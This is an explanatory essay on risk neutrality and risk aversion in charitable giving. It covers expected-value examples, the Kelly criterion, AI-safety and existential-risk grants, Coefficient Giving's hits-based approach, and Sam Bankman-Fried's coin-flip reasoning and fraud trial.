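# Risk neutrality, risk aversion and long-shot philanthropy

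## What it means for a donor to be risk-neutral or risk-averse

A donor is risk-neutral if she ranks projects by their expected value alone, and risk-averse if she will give up some expected value to narrow the spread of possible outcomes. The distinction comes from economics and decision theory, where it usually concerns money. It matters in philanthropy because many of the projects donors could fund will probably fail, such as a drug that may not work, a campaign for a law that may never pass, or research on a danger that somebody else may avert anyway. Donors who fund such projects usually reason that a rare success would be large enough to make up for the failures, but few apply this reasoning consistently. Lewars (2026), who advises large donors, reports in *Most donors get risk wrong* that many of them hold the money they plan to give in a single company's stock, which is close to the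 greatest risk possible, and then give it only to the charities with the most evidence behind them.

### Expected value and spread

The expected value of an option is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023), by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, gives the example of a donor who can press one of two buttons. Button A has a 99% chance of saving ten people. Button B has a 1% chance of saving 1,200 people and otherwise saves nobody. If each life saved counts as one unit of value, the expected value of A is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 and that of B is 0.01 × 1,200 = 12. A risk-neutral donor presses B because its expected value is higher, knowing that she will almost certainly save nobody when she could almost certainly have saved ten people.

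The word "expected" is a little misleading here, because twelve is an average and nobody who presses B expects to save twelve people. Over a thousand such choices, a donor who always pressed B would save about 12,000 people, while one who always pressed A would save about 9,900. A donor who faces the choice once never sees the average, which may be part of why B makes people uneasy.

Bets with the same average payoff can differ greatly in risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives three examples. The first is a coin flip that pays 10 on heads and costs 1 on tails. The second is a coin flip that pays 1,000,010 on heads and costs 1,000,001 on tails. The third is a lottery with a million balls, one of which pays 5.5 million while each of the others costs 1. All three have an expected value of 4.5 (the lottery to within a rounding error), so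 a risk-neutral agent has no reason to prefer one to another, though nearly everybody else would.

Risk aversion is a dislike of spread for its own sake. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who is risk-averse about money and so prefers $100 for certain to an even chance of $50 or $150. Replacing the sure $100 with that gamble is a mean-preserving spread, which *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (Buchak, 2023) describes as moving some probability from the centre of a gamble towards both extremes while keeping the average the same. Replacing the $100 with a 10% chance of $50, an 80% chance of $100 and a 10% chance of $150 is a milder spread. Risk-averse people dislike both changes, and risk-neutral people are indifferent to them.

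### Diminishing returns are something else

Most people would take a sure $1 million for themselves over a 10% chance of $15 million. This is usually explained by the fact that extra money becomes less useful the more one has. The first million buys security, while the fifteenth adds very little. Tomasik (2013), in *When should altruists be financially risk-averse?*, observes that people tend to be just as cautious when they give, though the reason for caution is often much weaker there. A donor who wants to help the world's poorest people will not soon run out of people to help. Tomasik concludes that donors to large charities that can use much more money should be roughly risk-neutral and should not split their donations. He concludes the opposite for small start-up charities, because returns fall quickly at that scale and donors learn from backing several projects.

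Whether a donor prefers a gamble can therefore depend on the amount of money involved, even if their values stay the same. In *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, Wiblin (2022) would choose a 10% chance of $15 million for charity over a certain $1 million. Over a period of years, $15 million would increase the resources of the fields he is most likely to fund by less than 1%, so the last dollar would do nearly as much good as the first. If both amounts were a thousand times larger, he leans towards the certain $1 billion. The $15 billion would at least double those fields' resources, and perhaps multiply them by five, so the last grant would probably do less than half as much good per dollar as the first.

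In the second choice, a 10% chance of $15 billion is worth $1.5 billion in expected dollars. It does more expected good than a sure $1 billion only if the average dollar of the $15 billion does more than two-thirds as much good as the average dollar of the $1 billion. Whether it does is an empirical question about charities, and Wiblin allows that one could argue for either side. He can rank the options in both choices by expected good, without disliking risk, and still turn down the larger gamble.

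Aversion to risk in the good itself shows only when outcomes are measured in units of good. Suppose one programme saves 50 lives for certain and another has an even chance of saving 25 or 75. The seventy-fifth life matters as much as the first, so diminishing returns can't explain a preference for the sure 50. A donor who still prefers it is risk-averse in what *Risk aversion* (2022), an entry in the wiki of the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a pure sense. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.) The entry notes that pure risk aversion looks irrational under a variety of assumptions, but that some philosophers defend it. One of them is Buchak, whose theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows a rational agent to give worse outcomes more weight than their probability.

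### What a cautious donor may be averse to

People who call a grant "too risky" can have different worries about it. Rethink Priorities distinguishes three of them, and much of the disagreement about long shots comes from confusing them.

A donor who is risk-averse about the world prefers a less variable total of good in the world to a more variable total with the same expected value. Above all, she wants to prevent the worst states of the world or make them less bad. It doesn't matter to her whether she is the one who prevents them.

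Difference-making risk aversion is a preference for less variation in the good that one's own action adds, compared with doing nothing. A donor with this preference worries that her money may achieve nothing or do harm. A risk-neutral donor ranks her options the same way whether she considers the difference she makes or the value of the world as a whole. The difference she makes is the value of the world with her action minus its value without it, and the expected value of the world without it is the same whichever option she picks, so subtracting it cannot change her ranking. Greaves and colleagues show that the two rankings can differ for a risk-averse donor.

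Ambiguity aversion is a preference for bets whose probabilities are well established over bets whose probabilities are guesswork. In the classic illustration, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and a second holds 100 balls, red or black, in unknown proportions. A player wins $100 for drawing a named colour. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn whichever colour they have to bet on. No single estimate of the second urn's contents can justify that preference, because anyone who thinks it holds fewer than 50 black balls should also think it holds more than 50 red ones, and so should choose it when betting on red.

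### One donation under each attitude

Buchak compares a steady programme, which is nearly certain to do a small amount of good, with "existential insurance", which slightly lowers the chance of a massively bad event. Her examples are malaria nets for the first and a campaign against nuclear weapons for the second. She gives both programmes the same expected value to isolate the effect of attitudes to risk. In her toy model, the world's value is −100 after the catastrophe and 0 if events take their ordinary course. The steady programme adds just over 1 unit if events take their ordinary course, and the insurance cuts the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. She leaves the background chance of catastrophe open. The figures below are for a 20% chance and leave out a third, very good state that she also allows for.

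| Option | Chance of catastrophe | Value if it happens | Value if it does not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No donation | 20% | −100 | 0 | −20 |
| Steady programme | 20% | −100 | 1.25 | −19 |
| Existential insurance | 19% | −100 | 0 | −19 |

Each programme improves on doing nothing by exactly one unit, so the risk-neutral donor is indifferent between them.

A donor who is risk-averse about the world chooses the insurance over the steady programme. Both have the same expected value, but the steady programme leaves the worst state one percentage point more likely and adds good to states that were already fine. She dislikes this because it is a mean-preserving spread of the insurance's outcomes.

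A donor who is averse to risk in the difference she makes compares each option with doing nothing. The steady programme has an 80% chance of adding 1.25 units and a 20% chance of adding none. The insurance has a 1% chance of adding 100 units and a 99% chance of adding none. The averages are still equal, but the insurance now has the wider spread, so she funds the steady programme. Both donors describe themselves as risk-averse, yet they fund opposite causes.

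To bring in ambiguity, suppose nobody knows whether the insurance cuts the risk by 0.5 or 1.5 percentage points. Its expected gain then lies between 0.5 and 1.5 units. One common rule, α-maximin, takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected values. A donor who puts three-quarters of the weight on the lowest value values the insurance at 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.75 units. This is less than the 1 unit she gets from the steady programme, so she too pays for the nets.

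That last result is less secure than it looks, because the example treats the 20% background risk as known. Greaves and colleagues point out that the actual risk of extinction is already extremely ambiguous, and they see no particular reason why a project that reduces it should make the overall state of the world more ambiguous. On their account, ambiguity aversion favours the steady programme only if the donor applies it to the difference she makes.

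Buchak adds another option to her model, an existential lottery, which slightly raises the chance of a massively good event such as the settlement of other galaxies. Donors who avoid risk in the world's total rank the insurance first, and donors who seek it rank the lottery first. To Buchak's surprise, neither group ranks the steady programme first. So when expected values are equal, a donor who supports malaria nets "because existential risk is too risky" cannot be appealing to risk aversion about the world. That donor must have in mind either ambiguity or their own chance of achieving something. Real programmes seldom have equal expected values, and when the values differ, a donor's attitude to risk affects the ranking but doesn't necessarily decide it.

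### Existential risk and the effect of one grant

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The standard example of a long shot against it is a grant for AI safety, meaning research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe. Many people who support this work think such a catastrophe is quite likely, but a grant to prevent it is still a long shot because so many governments, companies and other donors also affect the outcome. The probability of the catastrophe may be 20% or more while the probability that a particular grant prevents it is tiny.

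Thornley (2026) stresses this distinction between baseline risk and marginal impact in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, and a Pascal's mugging is a demand backed by a promise so large that paying has the higher expected value, however unlikely the promise is to be kept. Thornley argues that whether donating to AI safety is a Pascal's mugging depends on the probability that the donor's action averts the catastrophe, so a high p(doom) is not enough to rule it out.

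Two small units make such probabilities easier to handle. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, here an absolute cut of 0.0001 in the probability of existential catastrophe. A microdoom, which Jurkovic uses in *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, is an absolute cut of one in a million, so 100 microdooms make a basis point. An absolute cut of 10 percentage points lowers a 20% risk to 10%, whereas a relative cut of 10% lowers it only to 18%. A grant that averts one microdoom lowers a 20% risk to 19.9999%. This is a net figure that accounts for the chance that the project might raise the risk instead, which Rethink Priorities includes in its models of existential-risk projects.

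Jurkovic calculates that, with 8 billion people alive, one microdoom corresponds to about 8,000 lives in expectation, not counting future generations. If the grant cannot backfire, there is a 999,999-in-a-million chance that it makes no difference to whether the catastrophe happens. A risk-neutral donor compares the grant's cost with the cost of saving 8,000 people some other way, while a donor who is averse to risk in the difference she makes focuses on how likely the grant is to make no difference.

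Risk neutrality can also be hard to accept at very long odds. Rethink Priorities follows its choice between two buttons with a version in which B has one chance in 100 billion of saving 1.2 trillion lives. The expected value is still 12 lives, so a donor who pressed B at odds of one in a hundred, purely because 12 is more than 9.9, has the same reason to press it now. Many people who accepted the first bet would refuse this one, but it is hard to say at what odds they should have stopped. The questions for long-shot philanthropy are therefore whether expected value can justify a grant that will probably achieve nothing and, if it can, whether that justification fails at some point between the odds of the first bet and those the mugger offers.

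## A foundation that treats a sure 500 lives and a 10% chance of 5,000 as equal

Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing. The funder regards them as equally promising because both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, at $2,000 each. Donors who agree usually argue that any one donor is small relative to the world, that the results of many bets average out, and that the people who benefit do not care whose grant saved them. These arguments work well for these two grants but less well for AI safety.

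### The funder's rule

Coefficient Giving, which makes grants and advises other donors, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its partner Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016), who with Tuna had to approve every grant at the time, wrote that Open Philanthropy was open to supporting work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. He suspected that much of the best philanthropy is a "hits business" like venture capital, in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures.

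Karnofsky's evidence came mostly from history. Open Philanthropy pointed to the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which helped to start the Green Revolution, and to Katharine McCormick's funding of the research behind the contraceptive pill. People commonly credit the Green Revolution with saving a billion lives. If the Rockefeller Foundation deserves a thousandth of the credit, it saved a million lives. At $2,000 per life, that would make up for $2 billion of grants that achieved nothing. But we can't tell from a list of successes how many similar gambles failed. Karnofsky conceded that survivorship bias was possible, though he added that he was choosing from a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists.

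The funder's own record is hard to judge for the same reason. Coefficient Giving began making large grants to David Baker's protein-design laboratory in 2017, and Baker won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. The funder also paid for campaigns that won cage-free commitments from more than 2,700 companies. It contrasts these with its work on gene drives, which has not yet saved anyone from malaria, and its advocacy for pandemic preparedness, where most of the proposed public funding never came through. It gives no totals, so readers can't tell from these examples whether the hits have made up for the misses.

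In everyday grantmaking, the rule becomes a minimum return. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* sets the minimum at about 2,000 times the good done by giving the same money to people who earn $50,000 a year, one dollar to each. That is roughly a year of healthy life for every $50. A near-certain return of 3,000 times meets the minimum, and so does a 10% chance of 30,000 times. One grant that met it went to a team developing a cheap, portable scanner for lead in paint. For the scanner to do much good, regulatory bodies had to validate it, and national regulators had to use it and then get lead out of the paint market. The funder estimated a probability for each step and multiplied them, arriving at an expected cut of 0.16% in the global burden of lead. That was worth about 23,000 years of healthy life for $350,000, a return of some 6,500 times.

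Risk neutrality is not a preference for long shots. Coefficient Giving has committed $4.5 billion over three years to the recommendations of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that looks for health programmes with strong evidence behind them, such as mosquito nets (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*). It also funds AI safety. It backs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), and its *Project Tailwind* invites founders to start ambitious AI safety projects.

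Coefficient Giving's neutrality has a limit. Its *Worldview Diversification* argues that donors can take bigger risks than investors, because philanthropy has no equivalent of bankruptcy, and should aim for the greatest expected impact. Yet the funder divides its money among four broad outlooks, which differ on questions such as how much animals count and how far ahead to look. It doubts that a common scale exists for comparing them, and it accepts that it will fail to maximise impact by any single standard. It also expects returns to fall within each outlook as spending grows, and it wants to keep its options open. A donor with no dislike of risk could accept these reasons for splitting the money.

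### A small donor in a large world

In a 2013 post, Paul Christiano wrote that his "knee-jerk response" was that an altruist should be risk-neutral. He reasoned that twice the money does twice the good, because his own investments were tiny compared with those of all the world's philanthropists. He was thinking about returns to money, but the same reasoning applies to good itself, and economists have a standard approximation for estimating how far it holds.

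Take a donor who is risk-averse about the world's total good and maximises expected utility. Her utility, u, rises more and more slowly as the total grows. Let W be the total without her grant, and let the grant add an uncertain amount X with mean m and variance σ². Her risk premium, π, is the expected good she would give up to exchange the gamble for a certainty:

u(W + m − π) = E[u(W + X)]

Because X is tiny beside W, only a very short stretch of the utility curve matters, and over that stretch the curve is a straight line with a slight bend. The slope is u′(W). The bend is u″(W), which is negative for a risk-averse donor. The bend costs her about ½ × −u″(W) × σ² in expected utility. Dividing by the slope turns that loss back into units of good:

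π ≈ ½ × (−u″(W) / u′(W)) × σ²

Relative risk aversion, R, is −W × u″(W) / u′(W). It measures the percentage by which an extra unit of good loses value when the total rises by 1%. Substituting it gives:

π ≈ ½ × R × σ² / W

For the 10% grant, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 5,000², or 2.25 million. Suppose each of the world's 8 billion people counts as one unit and R is 1, which makes utility logarithmic, so that every doubling of the total is worth the same. The premium is then 2.25 million divided by 16 billion, or about 0.00014 of a life. This donor is risk-averse, but she still values the gamble as much as saving 499.99986 lives for certain. At $2,000 a life, the premium is 28 cents on a million-dollar grant, or $2.80 if she is ten times as risk-averse.

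The result depends on how much of the world the donor counts. If she cares only about a district of 100,000 people, the premium rises to about 11 lives, or 2% of the grant's expected value. A donor who is averse to risk in the difference she makes herself doesn't count the rest of the world at all, so there is no large background to dilute the gamble. The small-donor argument doesn't apply to her, or to somebody who stakes an entire fortune large enough to matter to a cause.

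A less obvious assumption is that the grant's success is unrelated to how the rest of the world fares. If the two are linked, the donor should subtract a further R × cov(W, X) / W, where cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. Suppose the world's total has a standard deviation of 10% and a correlation of 0.1 with the grant's success. With R at 1, she marks the grant down by about 15 lives, a hundred thousand times the original premium. If the grant tended equally strongly to succeed when the world was doing badly, she would mark it up by the same amount. Fifteen lives is only 3% of 500, so she remains close to risk-neutral, but her remaining caution should depend almost entirely on how the grant's success is linked to the rest of the world rather than on its odds.

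### Many bets and one outcome

A foundation makes many grants, and if their results are independent, good and bad luck largely cancel out. The table shows the effect of repeating the grant that has a 10% chance of saving 5,000 lives. Spread is the standard deviation of lives saved divided by the expected number.

| Number of grants | Chance that all fail, independent grants | Spread, independent grants | Chance that all fail, one shared outcome | Spread, one shared outcome |
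|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 300% | 90% | 300% |
| 10 | 35% | 95% | 90% | 300% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 30% | 90% | 300% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 9.5% | 90% | 300% |

Funding many gambles makes a modest advantage in expected value dependable, but it doesn't make gambles better than sure grants of the same expected value. A hundred sure grants save exactly 50,000 people, while a hundred gambles save 50,000 give or take 15,000. If each gamble instead had a 10% chance of preventing 10,000 deaths, a single one would beat the sure grant one time in ten, but a hundred would match or beat a hundred sure grants about 98% of the time. A donor with enough money for hundreds of grants therefore gives up very little safety by funding whichever has the higher expected value.

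This holds only if the grants are close to independent. If the correlation between each pair is even 0.1, the spread never falls below 95%, the level ten independent grants would reach, however many grants the foundation makes.

In AI safety, the grants share one outcome. Research projects can succeed or fail separately, so their technical results average out. Suppose a funder backs 1,000 projects, each with a 10% chance of technical success, and that each success cuts the risk of catastrophe by ten microdooms and the cuts add up. The funder can be almost sure of between 70 and 130 successes, which together lower the risk by about 1,000 microdooms, say from 20% to 19.9%. But advanced AI arrives only once, so the whole programme is still a single long shot, with about a one in a thousand chance of making the difference between catastrophe and survival.

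A risk-neutral funder can support AI safety even if its long shots don't average out across a portfolio, because she judges each grant by its expected value. Donors who accept long shots only because they expect the portfolio as a whole to succeed would have to justify AI safety grants by expected value alone.

### Whoever does the rescuing

Greaves and colleagues imagine two people, Abdullah and Jacinta, passing a pond where a child is in danger of drowning. There is room for only one rescuer, and Abdullah is better placed. Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one who does good. The child would have been better off if she had held back. On this view, benevolence gives everybody the same aim, so it cannot matter to a benevolent donor whether her own grant or someone else's is the one that succeeds.

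The point holds from the perspective of the beneficiaries of Coefficient Giving's two grants. Suppose the same 5,000 people are in danger in both cases and the sure grant would save 500 of them at random. Each person then has a 10% chance of rescue under either grant. None of them has a selfish reason to prefer one grant, or any reason to care about the foundation's success rate. The grants differ only in whether the 5,000 live or die together. Someone might reasonably mind that, but it is a concern about the world rather than the donor.

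This argument carries over to AI safety better than the other two. People who live through the arrival of advanced AI will not care whether a foundation, a government or a company's own engineers averted the catastrophe. But the argument does not justify counting what others would have done anyway. If another funder was about to pay for the same project, a donor's grant averts nothing. For this reason, Open Philanthropy was wary of projects that suited another funder. It also noted that the other funder might have turned them down for good reasons.

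### When the prize is survival

The small-donor formula does not work for existential risk. If we treat a grant that averts one microdoom as a one-in-a-million chance of adding 8 billion lives, the formula gives a premium of 4,000 lives, half the grant's expected value. That answer is unreliable because the approximation holds only for additions that are tiny compared with the background. The calculation also wrongly assumes that the 8 billion lives are added to a world that already has 8 billion, when the grant makes a difference only if the world would otherwise have lost nearly everything.

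The exact calculation is simpler than the approximation. Let p be the probability of catastrophe without the grant, S the value of the world if it survives, and C its value after a catastrophe. Without the grant, expected utility is p × u(C) + (1 − p) × u(S). The grant lowers p by a small amount δ. Subtracting the first expected utility from the second leaves:

Gain = δ × [u(S) − u(C)]

The grant's value doesn't depend on the starting risk. It equals δ, the change in probability, times the utility gap between survival and catastrophe, however curved u is. Risk aversion changes the gap but not δ, so a grant with a tenth of the effect on the risk is worth a tenth as much to a risk-averse donor, just as it is to a risk-neutral one.

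Suppose that a catastrophe leaves 80 million people alive, or 1% of the present population. (Logarithmic utility can't handle extinction, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.) A risk-neutral donor sees a loss of 7.92 billion lives, so she values one microdoom at 7,920 lives. For a donor with logarithmic utility, the loss is the logarithm of 100, about 4.6. Saving one more person in a surviving world of 8 billion adds one eight-billionth to her utility, so the loss is equivalent to 36.8 billion such lives, and a microdoom to 36,800. Compared with a programme that saves lives only if the catastrophe doesn't happen, the AI safety grant is therefore more than four times as attractive to the risk-averse donor as to the risk-neutral one.

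The ranking can change if the other programme helps people who would survive even if the catastrophe happened. A cautious donor would value that programme highly for the help it would give in the post-catastrophe world of 80 million, where she counts each extra life a hundred times as heavily. At a baseline risk of 20%, the microdoom is then worth only about 1,770 of those lives to her, compared with 7,920 for the neutral donor. Greaves and colleagues say that risk aversion about the world's total can in general either strengthen or weaken the case for preventing catastrophes, though one might expect it to strengthen the case.

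The donor cannot dismiss the grant in either comparison just because its chance of success is small. She can argue that δ or the gap is smaller than the applicant believes. She can even cap utility, which limits the size of the gap and therefore the value of a given cut in risk, but that value still shrinks only in proportion to the probability. To give tiny chances less than proportional weight, she has to abandon expected utility for another theory, such as Buchak's.

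### Why the funder may still choose the safer grant

Coefficient Giving thinks uncertainty can favour a lower-risk grant in practice, even when a riskier one has the higher expected value on paper. Unlike its example, real grants seldom come with firm numbers, and the funder suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. Failed bets can also do harm. A badly run advocacy campaign, for instance, might set back the policy it was meant to advance.

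A foundation can prefer the sure grant without disliking risk if it corrects the long shot's expected value. If the 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths is really 9%, the grant prevents 450 in expectation, fewer than the sure 500. If failure also does harm equivalent to 20 deaths, the figure falls to about 432. The sure grant is less exposed to such mistakes because it does not depend on a guess about an unlikely success. How far to mark down an impressive estimate is a separate problem, and it gets harder as the promised benefit grows.

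To address this, Coefficient Giving has its grant investigators forecast the odds of success and keep track of the results. This can work when the odds are one in ten. If a hundred independent grants with a forecast 10% chance produce only three successes, the forecasts were probably too optimistic. But the funder can't use such a record to check an estimate that one grant lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by a millionth. It can find out whether the research was done and whether anyone used it, but it must use judgment to estimate how that affects the probability of survival.

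## Sam Bankman-Fried and the double-or-nothing bet

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research, and said he meant to give away most of his fortune. In January 2022, ten months before both companies collapsed, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether a strict utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. "Yes, that I feel very strongly about," he answered in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022). Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of everything disappearing, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would play it and keep playing, double or nothing.

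Bankman-Fried raised two caveats. The second Earth would have to be out of reach of ours, because otherwise people might have settled it eventually anyway. He also wondered how a player could know that the odds were real, but then set both caveats aside. Cowen objected that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, as in the St Petersburg paradox, which concerns a coin game with infinite expected value that few people would pay much to enter. Bankman-Fried replied that it might lead instead to "an enormously valuable existence". He thought the mathematics became doubtful only at infinity.

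If the present world counts as one unit, one round has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02 units, and n rounds have an expected value of 1.02ⁿ. Twenty rounds therefore raise the expected value by about 49%. But the player must win every round to have anything left, and the chance of that is 0.51²⁰, or about 1.4 in a million. Winning all 20 would leave 1,048,576 Earths, which is why the average is still about 1.49.

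A foundation can reduce its risk by making many independent grants. In Cowen's game, however, each round stakes everything won so far, so repeated play makes ruin almost certain. A risk-neutral player still never has a reason to stop, because one more round always raises the expected value by 2%.

### How much to stake

Bankman-Fried had discussed smaller bets in a Twitter thread, which *On Kelly and altruism* reproduces and criticises. He imagined having $100,000 and being offered a coin that comes up heads 75% of the time and pays even money. The Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets that John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956, recommends staking half. Dubach (2026), in *Bet Sizing at the Frontier*, gives the formula:

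f = (bp − q) / b

Here f is the fraction of wealth to stake, p the chance of winning, q the chance of losing and b the winnings per dollar staked. For the 75% coin, f is 0.75 − 0.25, or one half.

The formula comes from asking how fast wealth grows over a long series of bets. A win multiplies the bettor's money by 1 + bf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Taking logarithms turns this string of multiplications into a sum, so luck averages out and the growth rate per bet settles at:

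g = p × ln(1 + bf) + q × ln(1 − f)

Kelly's fraction maximises g, but each bet multiplies expected wealth by 1 + f(bp − q). Whenever the odds are favourable, this rises linearly with f, so a bettor maximises expected wealth by staking everything. The table shows what happens to $100,000 after 20 flips of the 75% coin.

| | Stake half each time (Kelly) | Stake everything each time |
|---|---|---|
| Average result | $8.7 million | $333 million |
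| Median result | $1.4 million | $0 |
| Chance of ending with nothing | 0% | 99.7% |

The average in the right-hand column comes entirely from a 0.3% chance of about $105 billion. In Cowen's game, a player following Kelly's formula would stake only 2% of the world in each round, if that were possible. Expected value would then rise by 0.8% over 20 rounds, compared with 49% when betting everything each time, but there would be no chance of losing everything.

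Experts on the formula disagree about what it justifies. *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility* points to advantages that hold whatever the bettor's values are, such as the fastest long-run growth. *Kelly *is* (just) about logarithmic utility* answers that any good argument for using the formula assumes that each doubling of wealth is worth the same. The economist Paul Samuelson made a similar objection in 1979, as Dubach recounts. The table supports Samuelson's side in one respect, because a bettor who values the hundredth million as much as the first has no reason to prefer the left-hand column, even though she would almost certainly end up richer by choosing it.

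Bankman-Fried thought he was close to being that bettor. His other example was a one-off bet with a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. Kelly's formula gives a stake of about $10,000 out of the $100,000, but he would have risked more like $50,000, because his utility was "closer to linear". He planned to donate the money, and he estimated that spending on the world's problems was in the trillions of dollars. He reasoned that with so much already being spent, a donor maximising the logarithm of total spending would behave almost exactly like one maximising expected dollars.

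### When the donor is no longer small

The argument that donors should take financial risks was about a decade old by then. Carl Shulman made it in 2012 in *Salary or startup?*, an essay for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on doing good with their careers. He used data on American startups that had raised venture capital. About two-thirds of founding teams ended up with shares worth less than $1 million, but a few became so rich that the average was $9.2 million. That gamble is worth far less than its average to somebody who would spend the money on themselves, because each extra dollar benefits them less as they get richer. With a relative risk aversion of 2, a standard sort of estimate, it is worth about $900,000. A donor can value the part she means to give away at close to its full average, because the tenth vaccine she buys does as much good as the first.

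Shulman added the condition that the donations must not become huge relative to the cause. Tomasik, who made a similar case for risky careers in 2013, guessed that $1 billion would do at most about 300 to 500 times as much good as $1 million, because a billionaire has to find hundreds of good projects and will know each of them less well. On that guess, a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1 billion is worth at most about 30% to 50% as much as a certain $1 million, although the expected dollars are the same. He also advised two altruists who were both joining startups to choose different ones. If each startup has a 3% chance of paying $10 million, and money beyond the first $10 million adds little, splitting up nearly doubles the chance of getting that first $10 million.

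By 2022 Bankman-Fried no longer met Shulman's condition. 80,000 Hours introduced him that year as the largest single source of money committed to effective altruism and to projects for the long-term future. *On Kelly and altruism* argues that his thread compared his fortune with the wrong thing. A donor who wants the total pool of donations to grow should compare her money with the other money in the pool, whatever the size of the problem. She should bet boldly while her share is small and more cautiously as it becomes large.

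Kelly's formula can put rough numbers on this. Suppose a field has $10 billion, each doubling of that total does the same amount of good, and somebody offers one of its donors the 51% coin. The best stake is 2% of the pool, or $200 million. A donor with $100 million should bet all of it, while a donor with $5 billion should bet 4% of her fortune. If the pool were the $1 trillion in Bankman-Fried's thread, the best stake would be about $20 billion, and hardly any donor would be rich enough to need caution. The right stake therefore depends heavily on whether other people's spending on disease, climate and war achieves the same things as the donor's own grants, and most of it probably doesn't if the donor funds a few neglected fields.

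### What neutrality does and does not imply

There are three separate claims here: that an altruist should be risk-neutral about how much good she does, that she should be risk-neutral about money, and that she should be willing to stake everything repeatedly.

Someone who is risk-neutral about the good will be risk-neutral about money only if each extra dollar does about as much good as the last. Tomasik's billionaire can therefore be risk-neutral about the good and still turn down a fair bet with her fortune. A small donor who dislikes risk in the total good in the world is very nearly risk-neutral about money, despite not being risk-neutral about the good.

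Even a donor who is risk-neutral about money shouldn't always stake everything. Suppose she has $100,000 and can bet on the 75% coin today, and tomorrow she will be offered the 10,000-to-one bet with a maximum stake of $50,000. Tomorrow's bet is worth about $50 million to her in expectation. Staking all $100,000 today instead of half adds $25,000 to her expected winnings, but it also creates a 25% chance that she will have nothing to bet tomorrow, an expected loss of about $12.5 million. She should therefore keep half back, even though she isn't averse to risk. Without the maximum stake, she should bet everything on both days.

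Bankman-Fried gave a reason of this kind for staking $50,000 rather than the full $100,000: a donor who loses everything "can never bet again". His thread was therefore more cautious than what he told Cowen. That caution is not possible in Cowen's game, because every round puts the world's entire value at stake. With those odds guaranteed, risk neutrality about the good is enough to justify playing each round.

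### The testimony

Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had dated Bankman-Fried, testified against him in October 2023. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), she recalled him saying that he would happily flip a coin if tails destroyed the world, as long as heads made it twice as good. White, in *The FTX trial, day five*, gives the condition as *more* than twice as good. At exactly twice as good, a fair coin flip has no expected gain, so a risk-neutral person would be indifferent. Ellison also described him as willing to lose $10 million on a coin flip for the chance of winning somewhat more, according to Michigan Public (2023).

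She also testified that in 2021 Bankman-Fried asked her to model what would happen if Alameda put another $3 billion into venture investments. She concluded that the firm would find it almost impossible to repay its loans if lenders recalled them all at once, and she believed it would then have to use FTX customers' money. He made the investments anyway. Under cross-examination in *United States of America v. Samuel Bankman-Fried* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2023), she agreed that his judgement of risk had sometimes been better than hers. For example, she had thought that starting FTX might be a waste of time.

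The jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024) reported that Judge Lewis Kaplan called the coin-flip outlook "a leitmotif" of his judgement of the case when he sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison in March 2024. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

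### Does the collapse count against neutrality?

Defenders of neutrality can reply that the case discredits fraud and bad modelling, not neutrality about the good. Bankman-Fried took more than $8 billion from customers, and a risk-neutral altruist has to count their losses too. Suppose someone secretly stakes $8 billion of deposits on the 51% coin, meaning to repay the customers and give away the winnings. If a donated dollar does as much good as a lost deposit dollar does harm, the expected gain is 0.51 × $8 billion − 0.49 × $8 billion, or $160 million. That gain disappears if losing causes about $330 million of harm beyond the lost deposits, which is about 4% of the stake. *The Government’s Sentencing Memorandum* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2024) describes victims who lost their life savings or could no longer pay for a relative's care, so 4% looks like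 a very low estimate.

This reply is weaker if the gambler thinks he can spend the money much better than its owners. If a donated dollar does ten times as much good as a dollar left with its depositor, the same calculation favours the bet at any chance of winning above about 9%, before counting further harm. Prosecutors attributed such a belief to Bankman-Fried. But a risk-averse altruist who held it could also justify theft to herself, given good enough odds. A refusal to gamble with other people's money would rule out the theft, as would a realistic view of what happens when people do, and risk neutrality is compatible with both. It is also unclear how far altruism explains what he did. Prosecutors said he wanted power and influence, and spent customers' money on luxury property and political access.

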